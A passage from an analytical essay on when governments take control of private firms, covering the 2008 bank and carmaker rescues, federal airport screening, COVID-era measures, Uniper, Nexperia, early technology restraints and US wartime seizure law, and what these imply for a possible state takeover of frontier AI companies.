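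Wars also played some part in the later waves. The 1973 oil crisis grew out of a war between Israel and its neighbors, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to some of the recent takeovers. But most of the governments that nationalized property in those years were not fighting, and distant wars affected them through the price of fuel.

The third wave was the largest and peaked in 1975, when 28 countries carried out 83 expropriations. In the current wave, Mulder estimates that governments nationalized assets worth $239 billion to $544 billion between 2016 and 2026. The range is wide because people dispute what the assets were worth. Russia alone has seized more than $48 billion in ports, factories and consumer businesses since 2022.

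Several of Mulder's conditions explain what made takeovers feasible, rather than why governments wanted them. Inflation makes compensation cheaper, as it did after 1945. Capital controls, which many governments imposed in the 1930s, stop investors from moving their money abroad in protest. One country's success also encourages others. Investors can now move money very easily, which normally restrains governments, so Mulder infers that the political pressure for takeovers must be strong.

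Emergencies short of war are therefore enough to trigger some takeovers, and distinguishing rescues from commands helps show which ones. In a rescue, the government puts money into a firm that would otherwise fail and gains control as a condition of the money. In a command, it directs a firm that could survive on its own. The takeover of the American railroads in 1917 was mostly a command, and the bank takeovers of 2008 were rescues.

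### The rescues of 2008

| Company | Legal route | Largest government stake | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock (UK) | A special act of Parliament, February 2008 | 100% | Main business in January 2012, last loans in 2021 |
| Royal Bank of Scotland (UK) | Purchase of new shares from late 2008 | 84% | May 2025 |
| AIG (US) | A Federal Reserve loan, September 2008 | 77.9% at first, later 92% | December 2012 |
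| General Motors (US) | A sale in bankruptcy court, 2009 | 60.8% | December 2013 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (US) | Conservatorship, September 2008 | Right to buy about 80% of the common stock | None by the start of 2026 |

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, suffered a run by its depositors in September 2007. The government lent it money and spent five months looking for a private buyer, without success. The government had no standing power to nationalize a bank, so Parliament passed a nationalization act in three days. The act required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support, and on that assumption the shares were worth nothing. Shareholders challenged the assumption in the British courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost. Virgin Money later bought the main business for £747 million.

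The government took control of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) without a new law by buying newly issued shares that almost nobody else wanted. The Treasury put in about £45 billion and held the stake through a separate company that was supposed to keep ministers out of lending decisions. Although the rescue was intended to be temporary, the Treasury did not sell its last shares until May 2025, more than sixteen years later, at a loss of about £10 billion.

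The insurer AIG accepted an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve, which demanded most of the company's equity in return. In 2015 a federal judge found that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the shares. He awarded the shareholders no damages, because without the loan they would have had nothing, and an appeals court later threw out the claim. In both countries the owners of a failing firm were in a weak position in court.

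Officials also stretched the law for General Motors. The Senate blocked a rescue of the carmakers in December 2008, so President Bush lent them money that Congress had set aside for the financial system. Hanna describes how the Obama administration then required the company's chairman to resign as a condition of more help, put $30.1 billion into the bankruptcy and set up a new company, which bought the assets worth keeping. The government cut its stake to 33 percent in 2010 and sold the rest by the end of 2013. It lost $10 billion to $11 billion on the carmakers overall, and critics complained that it had sold too soon.

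Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, are the exception to the pattern of the government giving up control. A law of July 2008 let a new regulator put them into conservatorship, in which it runs a company without owning it. According to an explanation Hanna cites, the government never exercised its right to shares in the companies partly because full ownership would have added trillions of dollars to the public debt on paper. The Treasury put in about $190 billion and had collected about $300 billion in dividends by 2019. The Trump administration was discussing selling shares at the start of 2026, but the companies were still in conservatorship, evidently because a takeover that earns money and supports most of the country's mortgages is hard to end.

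The size of the government's stake in a company was a poor guide to how much control it used. It held 36 percent of Citigroup but agreed to cast most of its votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes. When it guaranteed loans to Chrysler in 1980, it held no shares, only a right to buy some, but a government board had to approve any sale of assets above $5 million and any labor contract above $10 million.

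American officials did not want to own banks. Elliott (2009), in *Bank Nationalization*, wrote that they were spending much of their time calming the markets by stressing how much they hoped to avoid nationalization. Hanna, in *The Crisis Next Time*, complains that policymakers never seriously considered keeping the banks for the long term. His own preferences may bias him against them, but the quick sales support his claim. Unlike Burleson in 1918, officials were not using the emergency to get something they had long wanted.

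One large failure can also lead to a government rescue without a national emergency, if a law sets out what officials should do. In 1984 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, took 80 percent of a failing bank, Continental Illinois, and replaced its board and top managers. It sold the last of its stake in 1991. The agency routinely takes temporary control of smaller failed banks. Congress also created Conrail in the 1970s to take over bankrupt railroads in the Northeast and Midwest. The country was at peace and its economy was growing when Conrail began running trains in 1976. The Reagan administration sold Conrail in 1987, once it was profitable.

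### Airport screening after September 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. Pay was low, staff turnover was very high, and many companies had broken safety rules. After hijackers passed through the checkpoints and killed nearly 3,000 people, both parties agreed that the government had to do more. According to Hanna, Democrats and some moderate Republicans wanted federal employees to do the screening. More conservative Republicans wanted to keep the companies but supervise them much more strictly, mainly because they did not want tens of thousands of new unionized federal workers.

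In November 2001 Congress chose federal employees to do airport screening, and the new Transportation Security Administration recruited and trained about 60,000 people in its first year. The agency still does most of the screening, although airports can apply to use private contractors under its supervision, as San Francisco has done.

The federal takeover of airport screening after the September 11 attacks is the clearest American case of a permanent takeover after a harm other than war, although President Bush was already calling the response to the attacks a war. The screening companies lost their business because the government thought they had done it badly, not because they had asked for help. Pushing them out also cost the government little. One of them, Huntleigh USA, sued for compensation, and a federal appeals court held in 2008 that the government had taken over an activity without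 taking the company's property. A state may therefore owe firms much less when it takes over their work than when it takes their assets.

But screening was an easy industry to replace because its main asset was a workforce, which the government could recruit and train within a year. Congress also had a second option that would probably have fixed many of the same problems. The attacks made the public less willing to leave the work with private firms at all.

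### COVID-19

The pandemic killed far more people than the 2001 attacks, and governments spent enormous sums responding to it, but they took long-term control of very few companies.

On March 27, 2020, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept federal orders for ventilators. The company had already announced plans to build them with a small manufacturer, Ventec. In April it received a contract for 30,000 machines at about $489 million, and it delivered them by the end of the summer. GM was financially healthy, and the government did not appoint managers or take shares, both of which it had done there in 2009.

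Britain's passenger railways came closer to a takeover. Fare income collapsed in March 2020, and the private operators would soon have run out of money. The government suspended their franchises and moved them to emergency contracts, under which it collected the fares, covered the costs and paid a management fee of up to 2 percent of those costs. The companies kept their names and staff, but the official statisticians reclassified them as part of the public sector because the government now controlled them. The franchises never returned. When ministers later decided to run the trains publicly, the operators' contracts already gave them little commercial freedom.

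Governments that needed private hospital capacity during the pandemic used different legal means to get it. Spain declared a state of alarm on March 14, 2020, and the next day a ministerial order let regional health authorities use private hospitals and their staff. The Irish government instead contracted for nearly all of the country's private hospitals for three months, and the English health service booked most private beds at cost. Spain's powers lapsed with the state of alarm in June, and Ireland let its contract end the same month. The private hospitals had lost most of their ordinary patients and so had good reason to cooperate, which makes it unclear whether Spain gained much from being able to compel them.

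Vaccines are the most instructive case because a few private companies had something every government urgently wanted. The United States bought doses in advance. In July 2020 it promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. In August it agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for another 100 million. Altogether, it signed large contracts with six manufacturers or partnerships.

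Nobody knew in the summer of 2020 which vaccines would work. Only three of the six candidates were in use in the United States by the end of 2021, so a government that had seized one company might well have seized the wrong one. Much of what it needed was the knowledge of researchers who could have left, and Pfizer's vaccine came from BioNTech, a German company that the US government could not seize. The manufacturers also wanted to sell, but were reluctant to build factories for a product that might fail. An advance order removed that risk.

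The government made limited use of compulsion, to give vaccine makers priority for materials and factory time. This imposed burdens of the kind Higgs describes, which do not appear in any budget. In December 2020, for example, the drug company Horizon warned of a shortage of its treatment for thyroid eye disease because vaccine orders had displaced the drug at a contract manufacturer. Several governments also restricted vaccine exports but left production to the companies.

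### Germany's gas companies in 2022

Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, had promised its customers gas at fixed prices. When Russia cut deliveries in the summer of 2022, Uniper had to buy replacement gas at many times the usual price. Its customers included hundreds of municipal utilities, which might have failed with it. In July the German government agreed to take a 30 percent stake. By September that was clearly too little, so the government agreed to buy out the majority owner, Fortum of Finland, for about €0.5 billion and to put in much more capital. It ended up with 99 percent of Uniper at a cost of about €13.5 billion.

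Germany rescued Uniper in peacetime. The company was not badly run by the standards of the time, although its dependence on one supplier now looks reckless. The rescue followed the pattern of 2008 fairly closely. The European Commission approved the aid on condition that Germany cut its stake to no more than 25 percent plus one share by the end of 2028.

In the same emergency, Germany took control of two companies because of who owned them. In April 2022 it put Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom, under a government trustee after Gazprom tried to dispose of it. In September it did the same to the German business of Rosneft, a Russian oil company with a large share in the refinery that supplies Berlin. Rosneft kept its shares but could no longer direct the business.

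### Nexperia

The Dutch government's action at Nexperia comes closest to a takeover of a healthy technology firm in peacetime. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that go into almost every car. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. On September 30, 2025, the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a supply law from 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls this the law's first use since 1952.

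Karremans acted on reports that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, equipment and patents to a foreign company he controlled, and planned to close or shrink the European sites afterwards. The order was meant to keep Nexperia's chips available to Europe in a future emergency. Its timing raised suspicions of another motive. Bits&Chips' *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* notes that the order came one day after it became clear that American export restrictions on Wingtech would also cover Nexperia. Karremans told parliament that he had not acted on another country's instructions.

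The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm production or know-how in Europe. It could last at most a year, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), and ordinary production was to continue. Whether this was a takeover is debatable. AP reported in February 2026 that the government had said it had effectively seized control. Karremans denied this in a second letter to parliament on November 19, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), and described the state as a supervisor. A veto is less than the power to run a company, but a minister who can reverse any important decision also has considerable influence over which decisions managers make.

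On October 1 several of Nexperia's own directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies, for an inquiry into mismanagement. The state joined the case to explain its order. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an independent trustee. The government insists that the court case was entirely separate from its order, and legally it was, but the order alone did not remove anyone. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member of the small party Volt, who accepted that the government had to step in, asked the minister whether the old law would have been enough without the court.

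China retaliated on October 4 by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and shipped them to Asia, where plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, packaged and tested the chips. The Dutch order could protect wafer production in Europe but could not make the Chinese plants deliver. Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production. After the United States and China reached a trade deal, exports resumed, and on November 19 Karremans suspended his seven-week-old order as a gesture of goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between sites.

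The company split even though the court's measures remained in force. The Dutch headquarters and the Chinese unit blamed each other for interrupted supplies, and in August 2026 the Chinese unit announced that it had built its own domestic supply chain, according to Digitimes' *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering, with fines of up to €300 million in total. The court-appointed officials may now look for new investors. Wingtech rejected their earlier proposal for new ownership as "expropriation", according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), and argues that the ruling has no force in China.

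Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and wrote off $1.18 billion for 2025, a year in which it would otherwise have earned about $414 million from operations. Karremans argued in November 2025 that without the order Europe would have lost the wafer factories too, which is a reasonable defence but can no longer be tested. The intervention seems to have saved the part of the company within reach of Dutch law and its European allies, but sped up the loss of the rest.

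The Nexperia case is a counterexample to the claim that states act only after war or harm. The government used a standby power meant for shortages, but the shortage began only afterwards.

### Rescue and command at AI companies

Outside war, governments have gone much further with failing firms than with healthy ones. Germany bought nearly all of Uniper, and the United States dismissed the head of General Motors. When governments gave orders to healthy firms, they mostly demanded a product, priority in delivery or a veto. The US takeover of airport screening went further, but it followed the September 11 attacks and involved work that the state could learn quickly. The trusteeships and the Nexperia order also went further, but those firms had foreign owners.

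This makes sense because a government has more bargaining power over a failing firm than over a healthy one. A failing firm's owners usually ask for the money and its shares are cheap, so the government can set terms without passing a law to force them. A healthy firm can sue, refuse or delay, and the state has to pay for what it takes.

A frontier AI company could end up in either position. If investors lost faith and it ran out of money, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, a government could take control much as the US government did at AIG, and shareholders might get very little, as happened at Northern Rock. It is less clear that any government would step in. Officials rescued banks and gas importers because other firms would have failed with them, but many customers of a failed AI company could switch to a rival's model within days. The case for a rescue would be stronger if lenders had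 too much money tied up in the company's data centers, or if the armed forces depended on its models.

A profitable AI company would be more like a vaccine maker. If it was willing to sell, buying its products would usually be simpler than seizing the company, and a government unsure which laboratory would build the best model would have good reason to keep several in business. The comparison fails if the company does not want to sell. Pfizer had no objection to people using its vaccine, but Anthropic refused some military uses of its models, and an advance order would not remove that kind of objection.

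One kind of takeover can also lead to the other. Germany first took control of Gazprom Germania to stop its owner from disposing of it. Russian sanctions then cut off much of the company's gas, and within eight months the government had lent it billions of euros and nationalized it. A government worried that a struggling AI laboratory might sell its models abroad could likewise start with a veto over the sale and end up paying the laboratory's running costs, such as electricity.

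## Why states rarely take control of dangerous technologies before a crisis

Governments that worry about a technology before it has done any damage are often unsure that the danger is real. The owners object, and most voters have not heard of the problem. Governments may also lack the money, staff or legal authority to take control. The Dutch minister who intervened at Nexperia could use an old supply law, suspected a particular executive and did not have to buy the company. Governments seldom have all these advantages when they try to act before any harm has occurred.

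### Seeing the danger while control is cheap

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could control it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because other industries and people's habits have come to depend on the technology.

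Leaded gasoline is a fairly good example. American companies began selling it in 1923, and several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year. A federal committee still decided in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. For decades the leading authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, whose research the industry funded. His findings led to a safe exposure limit that Genus and Stirling call erroneous. The US government began removing lead from gasoline only in the 1970s. By then refineries and car engines depended on it, and removing it took more than twenty years.

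The American telegraph fits the dilemma less well, because an official saw a danger early. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That One Year* recounts that Congress paid $30,000 in 1843 for the country's first line, which the Post Office took over in 1845. Cave Johnson, the postmaster general, warned Congress in 1846 that private individuals could not safely control such a powerful instrument without legal limits. Congress did not pay to extend the line, and the Post Office leased it out in 1847. By 1866 Western Union had bought its last two national competitors. Burleson's upper estimate for buying the telegraph companies in 1918 was about 6,000 times the cost of the first line.

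Collingridge would have expected the price to rise. But Johnson could only predict a harm, and his prediction evidently did not persuade Congress to spend the money. Officials may therefore need evidence that convinces others as well as themselves.

Frontier AI seems closer to Johnson's telegraph than to leaded gasoline. There have been many warnings, many of them from developers, but officials disagree about whether to believe them. Meanwhile, the technology is becoming entrenched. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that companies keep deploying AI in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognize the bad consequences only after serious harm.

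### A drug bill that hardly anyone noticed

Owners have an advantage when the public is not paying attention, and they can use it to delay even limited controls. The US drug law of 1938 took five years to pass, although it only put conditions on the sale of drugs, the third rung of the ladder of control.

The law then in force, passed in 1906, let the government act against adulterated or mislabeled drugs but did not require anyone to test a drug for safety. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a stronger bill in June 1933. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939) gives a detailed account of what followed. Cavers, a law professor, had helped draft the bill and admits that this makes him a biased judge.

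The public knew almost nothing about the bill. By Cavers's count, the New York Times put it on the front page once in five years, and that story was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He mainly blames newspapers and magazines, which expected to lose advertising under stricter rules. President Roosevelt supported the bill but never made it a priority.

The affected businesses paid close attention, and every member of the House had some of them in his district. One association that sent a lawyer to the hearings had 40,000 members, most of them retail druggists. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from seizing a suspect product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict such seizures. Apple growers fought limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to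 keep control of drug advertising, and the House sided with it, 190 to 70.

These opponents did not expect to block the bill forever. Cavers thinks they feared that defeating it outright would make customers suspicious, so they tried to get a law weak enough to accept. An AI company in the same position might likewise prefer a mild licensing law to no law.

### The deaths of 1937

In September and October 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug for infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) explains that the manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and had checked the mixture only for flavor, appearance and fragrance.

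Selling this product was legal. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it. The agency was also so small that almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists had to join the search for 240 gallons of a single product.

Congress passed the drug law the following June. It now included a clause that required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

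*Elixirs, diluents* (1995), a medical history of the poisoning, describes the law as a reaction to the deaths. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) examines this kind of explanation, which it calls the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. The paper describes this narrative as common among scholars of regulation.

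Carpenter doubts that catastrophe explains American drug laws. In his later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), he gives more credit to the FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped how people understood each crisis. According to a review in the magazine Asterisk, the press at first gave the deaths of 1937 limited coverage because most of the victims were Black men. Sympathy grew after a government report highlighted the death of a young white girl. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* adds that the report presented the deaths as avoidable and argued that only a change in the law would prevent more.

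Cavers's account, written soon after the events, supports much of this. He considers the deaths "directly responsible" for the clause on new drugs, which no earlier version of the bill had contained, but he thinks some law was likely to pass anyway. Five months after the law passed, he reports, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill, which strongly suggests that there had been no great public outcry.

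Resistance continued even after the deaths. In May 1938 the Senate passed a separate bill on new drugs without debate, but that spring the apple growers got a House committee to add a clause on court review that the agriculture secretary considered worse than no new law. Congress softened the clause before final passage. The disaster apparently overcame opposition to controls on untested drugs, the problem it illustrated, but made much less difference to the rest of the bill.

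Accounts differ on whether the FDA already wanted the power to approve drugs before 1937. Asterisk's reviewer reports that the agency was pressing for it. Cavers recalls that the drafters had instructions to work within the existing system, and he thought a full licensing scheme was politically impossible and perhaps beyond the science of the time. Both could be right, because an agency may want a power for years without thinking it worth requesting.

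### What makes an event change policy

Political scientists call a disaster of this kind a focusing event. The idea comes from John Kingdon, who argued that a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics usually develop separately. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes his main point, governments take up a policy when the three come together during a brief "policy window". In 1937 the deaths drew attention to a problem when a bill was already before Congress. Burleson's plan for the telephones was similarly ready when war came.

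Kingdon counted many things as focusing events, including a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this definition was too broad and would reserve the term for sudden, unpredictable events that push other business aside. He thinks such events help advocates partly by giving them better arguments. In his book *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, he also required that the public and officials learn of the event at about the same time. Otherwise, officials or companies can decide how to present it before anyone else hears of it.

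Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later, so an alarm can qualify. A secret demonstration of an AI model to a few officials would not meet the definition. It is harder to say how bad an event must be. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

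### Paying for a company that is doing well

Legal authority does not guarantee a takeover. In 1866 Congress gave the government an option to buy the lines of any telegraph company that accepted certain privileges, such as the right to build along post roads. The government could use the option after five years, even without an emergency, at a price set by five appraisers. Western Union accepted the privileges, but Congress never bought its lines.

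One objection to a government takeover of Western Union was the price. The company's stock had a face value of about $40 million, and the government still had more than $2 billion of debt from the Civil War. Compensation is a particular problem for early takeovers because the share price of a company that has not yet had a crisis reflects everything investors hope it will earn, which for a leading AI company is a great deal.

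A government with the money for a takeover still needs people who can run the business. The US Post Office relied on AT&T's managers in 1918 for this reason. An agency could build expertise in advance, but legislators have little reason to fund a staff of AI engineers for a takeover they do not expect.

### Peacetime purchases in Britain and France

Britain overcame all these obstacles without a war. The Post Office took over inland telegraphs on February 5, 1870. Businesses had complained for years about high prices, mistakes and telegraph offices far from town centers. Frank Scudamore, a Post Office official, proposed offering the service at ordinary post offices and charging one shilling to send twenty words anywhere in the country.

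Newspapers outside London supported the purchase because they disliked depending on the telegraph companies for news. American newspapers later helped defeat the drug bill, also for commercial reasons. The telegraph companies opposed the purchase until the government offered them twenty times their annual profits. Scudamore first estimated the cost at about £2.5 million, but the total passed £10 million once the Post Office had paid everyone and extended the network.

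This purchase made it much easier to buy the telephones later. Broadband Breakfast explains that a court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a telegraph, so private companies could operate only under Post Office licenses. When the National Telephone Company's license expired at the end of 1911, the Post Office bought its system. The company wanted almost £21 million but received about £12.5 million, because the terms excluded payment for future profits. The government had the law on its side and an experienced staff, and it could wait for the license to expire, much as ministers later did with the railways.

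The Post Office wanted a cheaper and more complete service, and fear had little to do with either purchase. In 1880 it also wanted to protect its telegraph revenue from the telephone.

France nationalized much of its aircraft industry in 1936 and 1937, more than two years before the Second World War. The Popular Front, a left-wing coalition, won the 1936 election, and a law passed that August allowed the state to expropriate companies that made war materials. The government merged most airframe makers into six regional companies under state control but left most engine production in private hands.

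Mulder places this nationalization in the wave that followed the Great Depression, but the Depression was probably not the main motive. Many people on the French left believed that private arms makers encouraged wars to profit from them. The air ministry also wanted larger and more modern factories, because Germany was rearming and French manufacturers were small and scattered.

The French case suggests that states can take over a technology before a war, although German rearmament certainly alarmed the government. It is weaker evidence about dangerous technologies, because the government feared German aircraft and French arms dealers and wanted more airplanes rather than fewer. Customers or the armed forces will support a takeover that promises more or cheaper service, but the only benefit supporters get from a takeover meant to slow a technology down is the prevention of a disaster.

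### Restraint without a takeover

Governments and scientists have sometimes restrained a technology early without taking it over. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by combining DNA from different species. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and most apparently did. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

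The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to private companies but passed none. The agency relaxed the rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

Nobody had been hurt when researchers accepted the pause, and the size of the danger was unknown. They accepted it partly because it required little of them and was easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge recommended decisions like this, which keep options open and cost little to correct. A takeover is nearly the opposite, because the state spends a great deal at the start and may struggle to undo it. Collingridge's dilemma therefore explains why states avoid early takeovers better than it explains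 why they avoid all early action.

The US government had much less success controlling cryptography. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing encryption methods that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, might be unable to break. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society in a letter that presenting such work at an international conference could violate arms export rules. The researchers went ahead. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application for an encryption device, then withdrew it after protests.

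The NSA understood cryptography better than almost anyone and saw the threat to its work early, but it had no law that could stop academics from publishing. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to censor cryptography research would violate the First Amendment. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency also could not cut off most of the cryptographers' funding, which is probably why they were harder to restrain than the biologists.

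Vermeer (2024) draws a similar contrast in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggesting that the approach used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but very risky, and urging caution about copying the one used for encryption. Frontier AI companies do not closely resemble the researchers in either field. Their small number makes them easier to supervise, but they do not depend on government grants and would lose a lot of money in a long pause.

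Early restraint also requires someone to decide exactly what to forbid. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that red lines and bans have historically been more effective, but that the harm they should prevent is hard to specify. The biologists could list the experiments that worried them, but a similar list for a general AI model would be much longer and soon out of date because the model has so many uses.

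### Early successes that few people notice

States may act early more often than it seems, because people write less about disasters that were prevented. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused thousands of severe birth defects in other countries. Few Americans knew about her refusal until the Washington Post published her story in July 1962. According to Asterisk's review, a Senate subcommittee had leaked the story to help a stalled drug bill. Congress passed the bill that October.

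Kelsey had used a power that Congress created after the deaths of 1937, so her early action depended on a previous disaster. The 1962 law also shows that harm in other countries can change policy at home, though in this case only after a deliberate leak.

The slow spread of nuclear weapons is easier to recognize as a success because people had predicted that they would spread quickly. Vermeer notes that President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Most technologies have no such forecast, so nobody can tell how much harm early restrictions prevented.

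Historians are much less likely to miss a state takeover of a technology than a decision to restrain one. A takeover usually needs a law, a payment or new managers, and all of these leave records. Historians might overlook a research pause in a few laboratories, but not the purchase of a national telephone company.

Relying on American history creates a more serious bias. Janson and Yoo point out that the United States was the exception among major countries because its telephones were privately owned. Anyone who claims that states rarely act early has to exclude the many public telephone systems elsewhere, on the ground that those governments wanted service, revenue or military readiness and were not acting mainly out of fear of the technology.

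Fear played a large part in at least one early ban. In 1837, before France had an electric telegraph, its parliament made it a crime to send signals over a private telegraph line without permission. The government worried that rebels and financial speculators would use such lines, and silk workers in Lyon had staged an uprising only three years earlier. A private industry had not yet developed, so there were few owners to resist the ban or demand compensation.

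## The emergency powers US law already gives over companies

An American president who wanted control of an AI company in a crisis would have to start with laws that Congress wrote for steel, ships and radio. A crisis can change public opinion within days, but passing a new statute usually takes longer. President Wilson could take over the railroads in 1917 because Congress had authorized it the year before. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such authorization and lost them after eight weeks.

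### Plant seizures in the Second World War

The conscription law of September 1940 let the president place compulsory orders for military goods and take over a plant whose owner refused to fill them. Congress had uncooperative owners in mind, but most seizures came from labor disputes, which the law fitted badly. At North American Aviation in 1941, workers rather than the owner had stopped production, so Roosevelt relied mainly on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

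In June 1943, after a series of coal strikes, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. The act let him seize any plant, mine or facility useful to the war if a labor dispute had interrupted production or threatened to. It also made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized plant. The government had to return each plant within 60 days after production recovered. Once the president proclaimed the end of hostilities, the government could not seize any more plants, but it could keep running those it held for up to six months.

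The government seized dozens of businesses during the war. Typically, one side in a labor dispute had rejected a ruling by the National War Labor Board, a tribunal of employers, union officials and members of the public. An officer or civilian official then arrived with an executive order, put up notices and asked the managers to keep running the business. Strikers usually went back to work, since they would now be striking against the government in wartime. Most owners got their plants back within weeks or months.

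Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, resisted more than most, defying the War Labor Board over a union contract. In April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office, and that December the Army seized stores in several cities. A district judge ruled that the law did not cover the company because a retailer produces nothing. An appeals court disagreed in June 1945, and the Army left in October before the Supreme Court could rule. An AI company could similarly object that a law about plants and the articles they produce does not cover it.

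### Truman and the steel mills

Nearly two years into the Korean War, the steelworkers called a strike for April 9, 1952. A federal wage board had recommended a raise, but the companies would not pay it without a bigger price increase than the government would allow. Hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next day, and Congress neither approved nor stopped it.

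Truman could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to seek a court order delaying the strike for 80 days. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions and called one law's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, the government argued that the danger to the nation gave the president an "inherent power" to act.

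In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had refused to grant such a power in 1947. Black also held that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Justice Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 when Congress had specifically authorized seizures of industrial facilities, which made it hard to argue that presidents needed no permission.

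Justice Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. It sorts presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

- The president's power is greatest when he acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
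- When he acts against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. As attorney general in 1941, he had defended the seizure of North American Aviation, but he now distinguished that case from the steel seizure, partly because the company was under direct contract to supply the government. He was also wary of emergencies as a source of power, and thought the framers of the Constitution suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

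Truman had seized the railroads under the 1916 act in August 1950, also because of a threatened strike, and kept them until May 1952. The war and the motive were much the same as with steel, so the statute seems to explain why the railroad seizure lasted longer. After the Court's decision, the steelworkers struck for 53 days. Truman asked Congress for the power to seize the mills, but Congress did not grant it, even though the country was at war.

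Congress has never specifically refused a power to seize AI companies, so a court might place such a seizure in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight," where the president's authority is uncertain. But the court could instead read the conditions in existing seizure laws as the limits Congress intended.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, but it is weaker now than it was under Truman. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, along with its powers over wages, prices and labor disputes. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, says some people still see the act as a way to "nationalize" industry.

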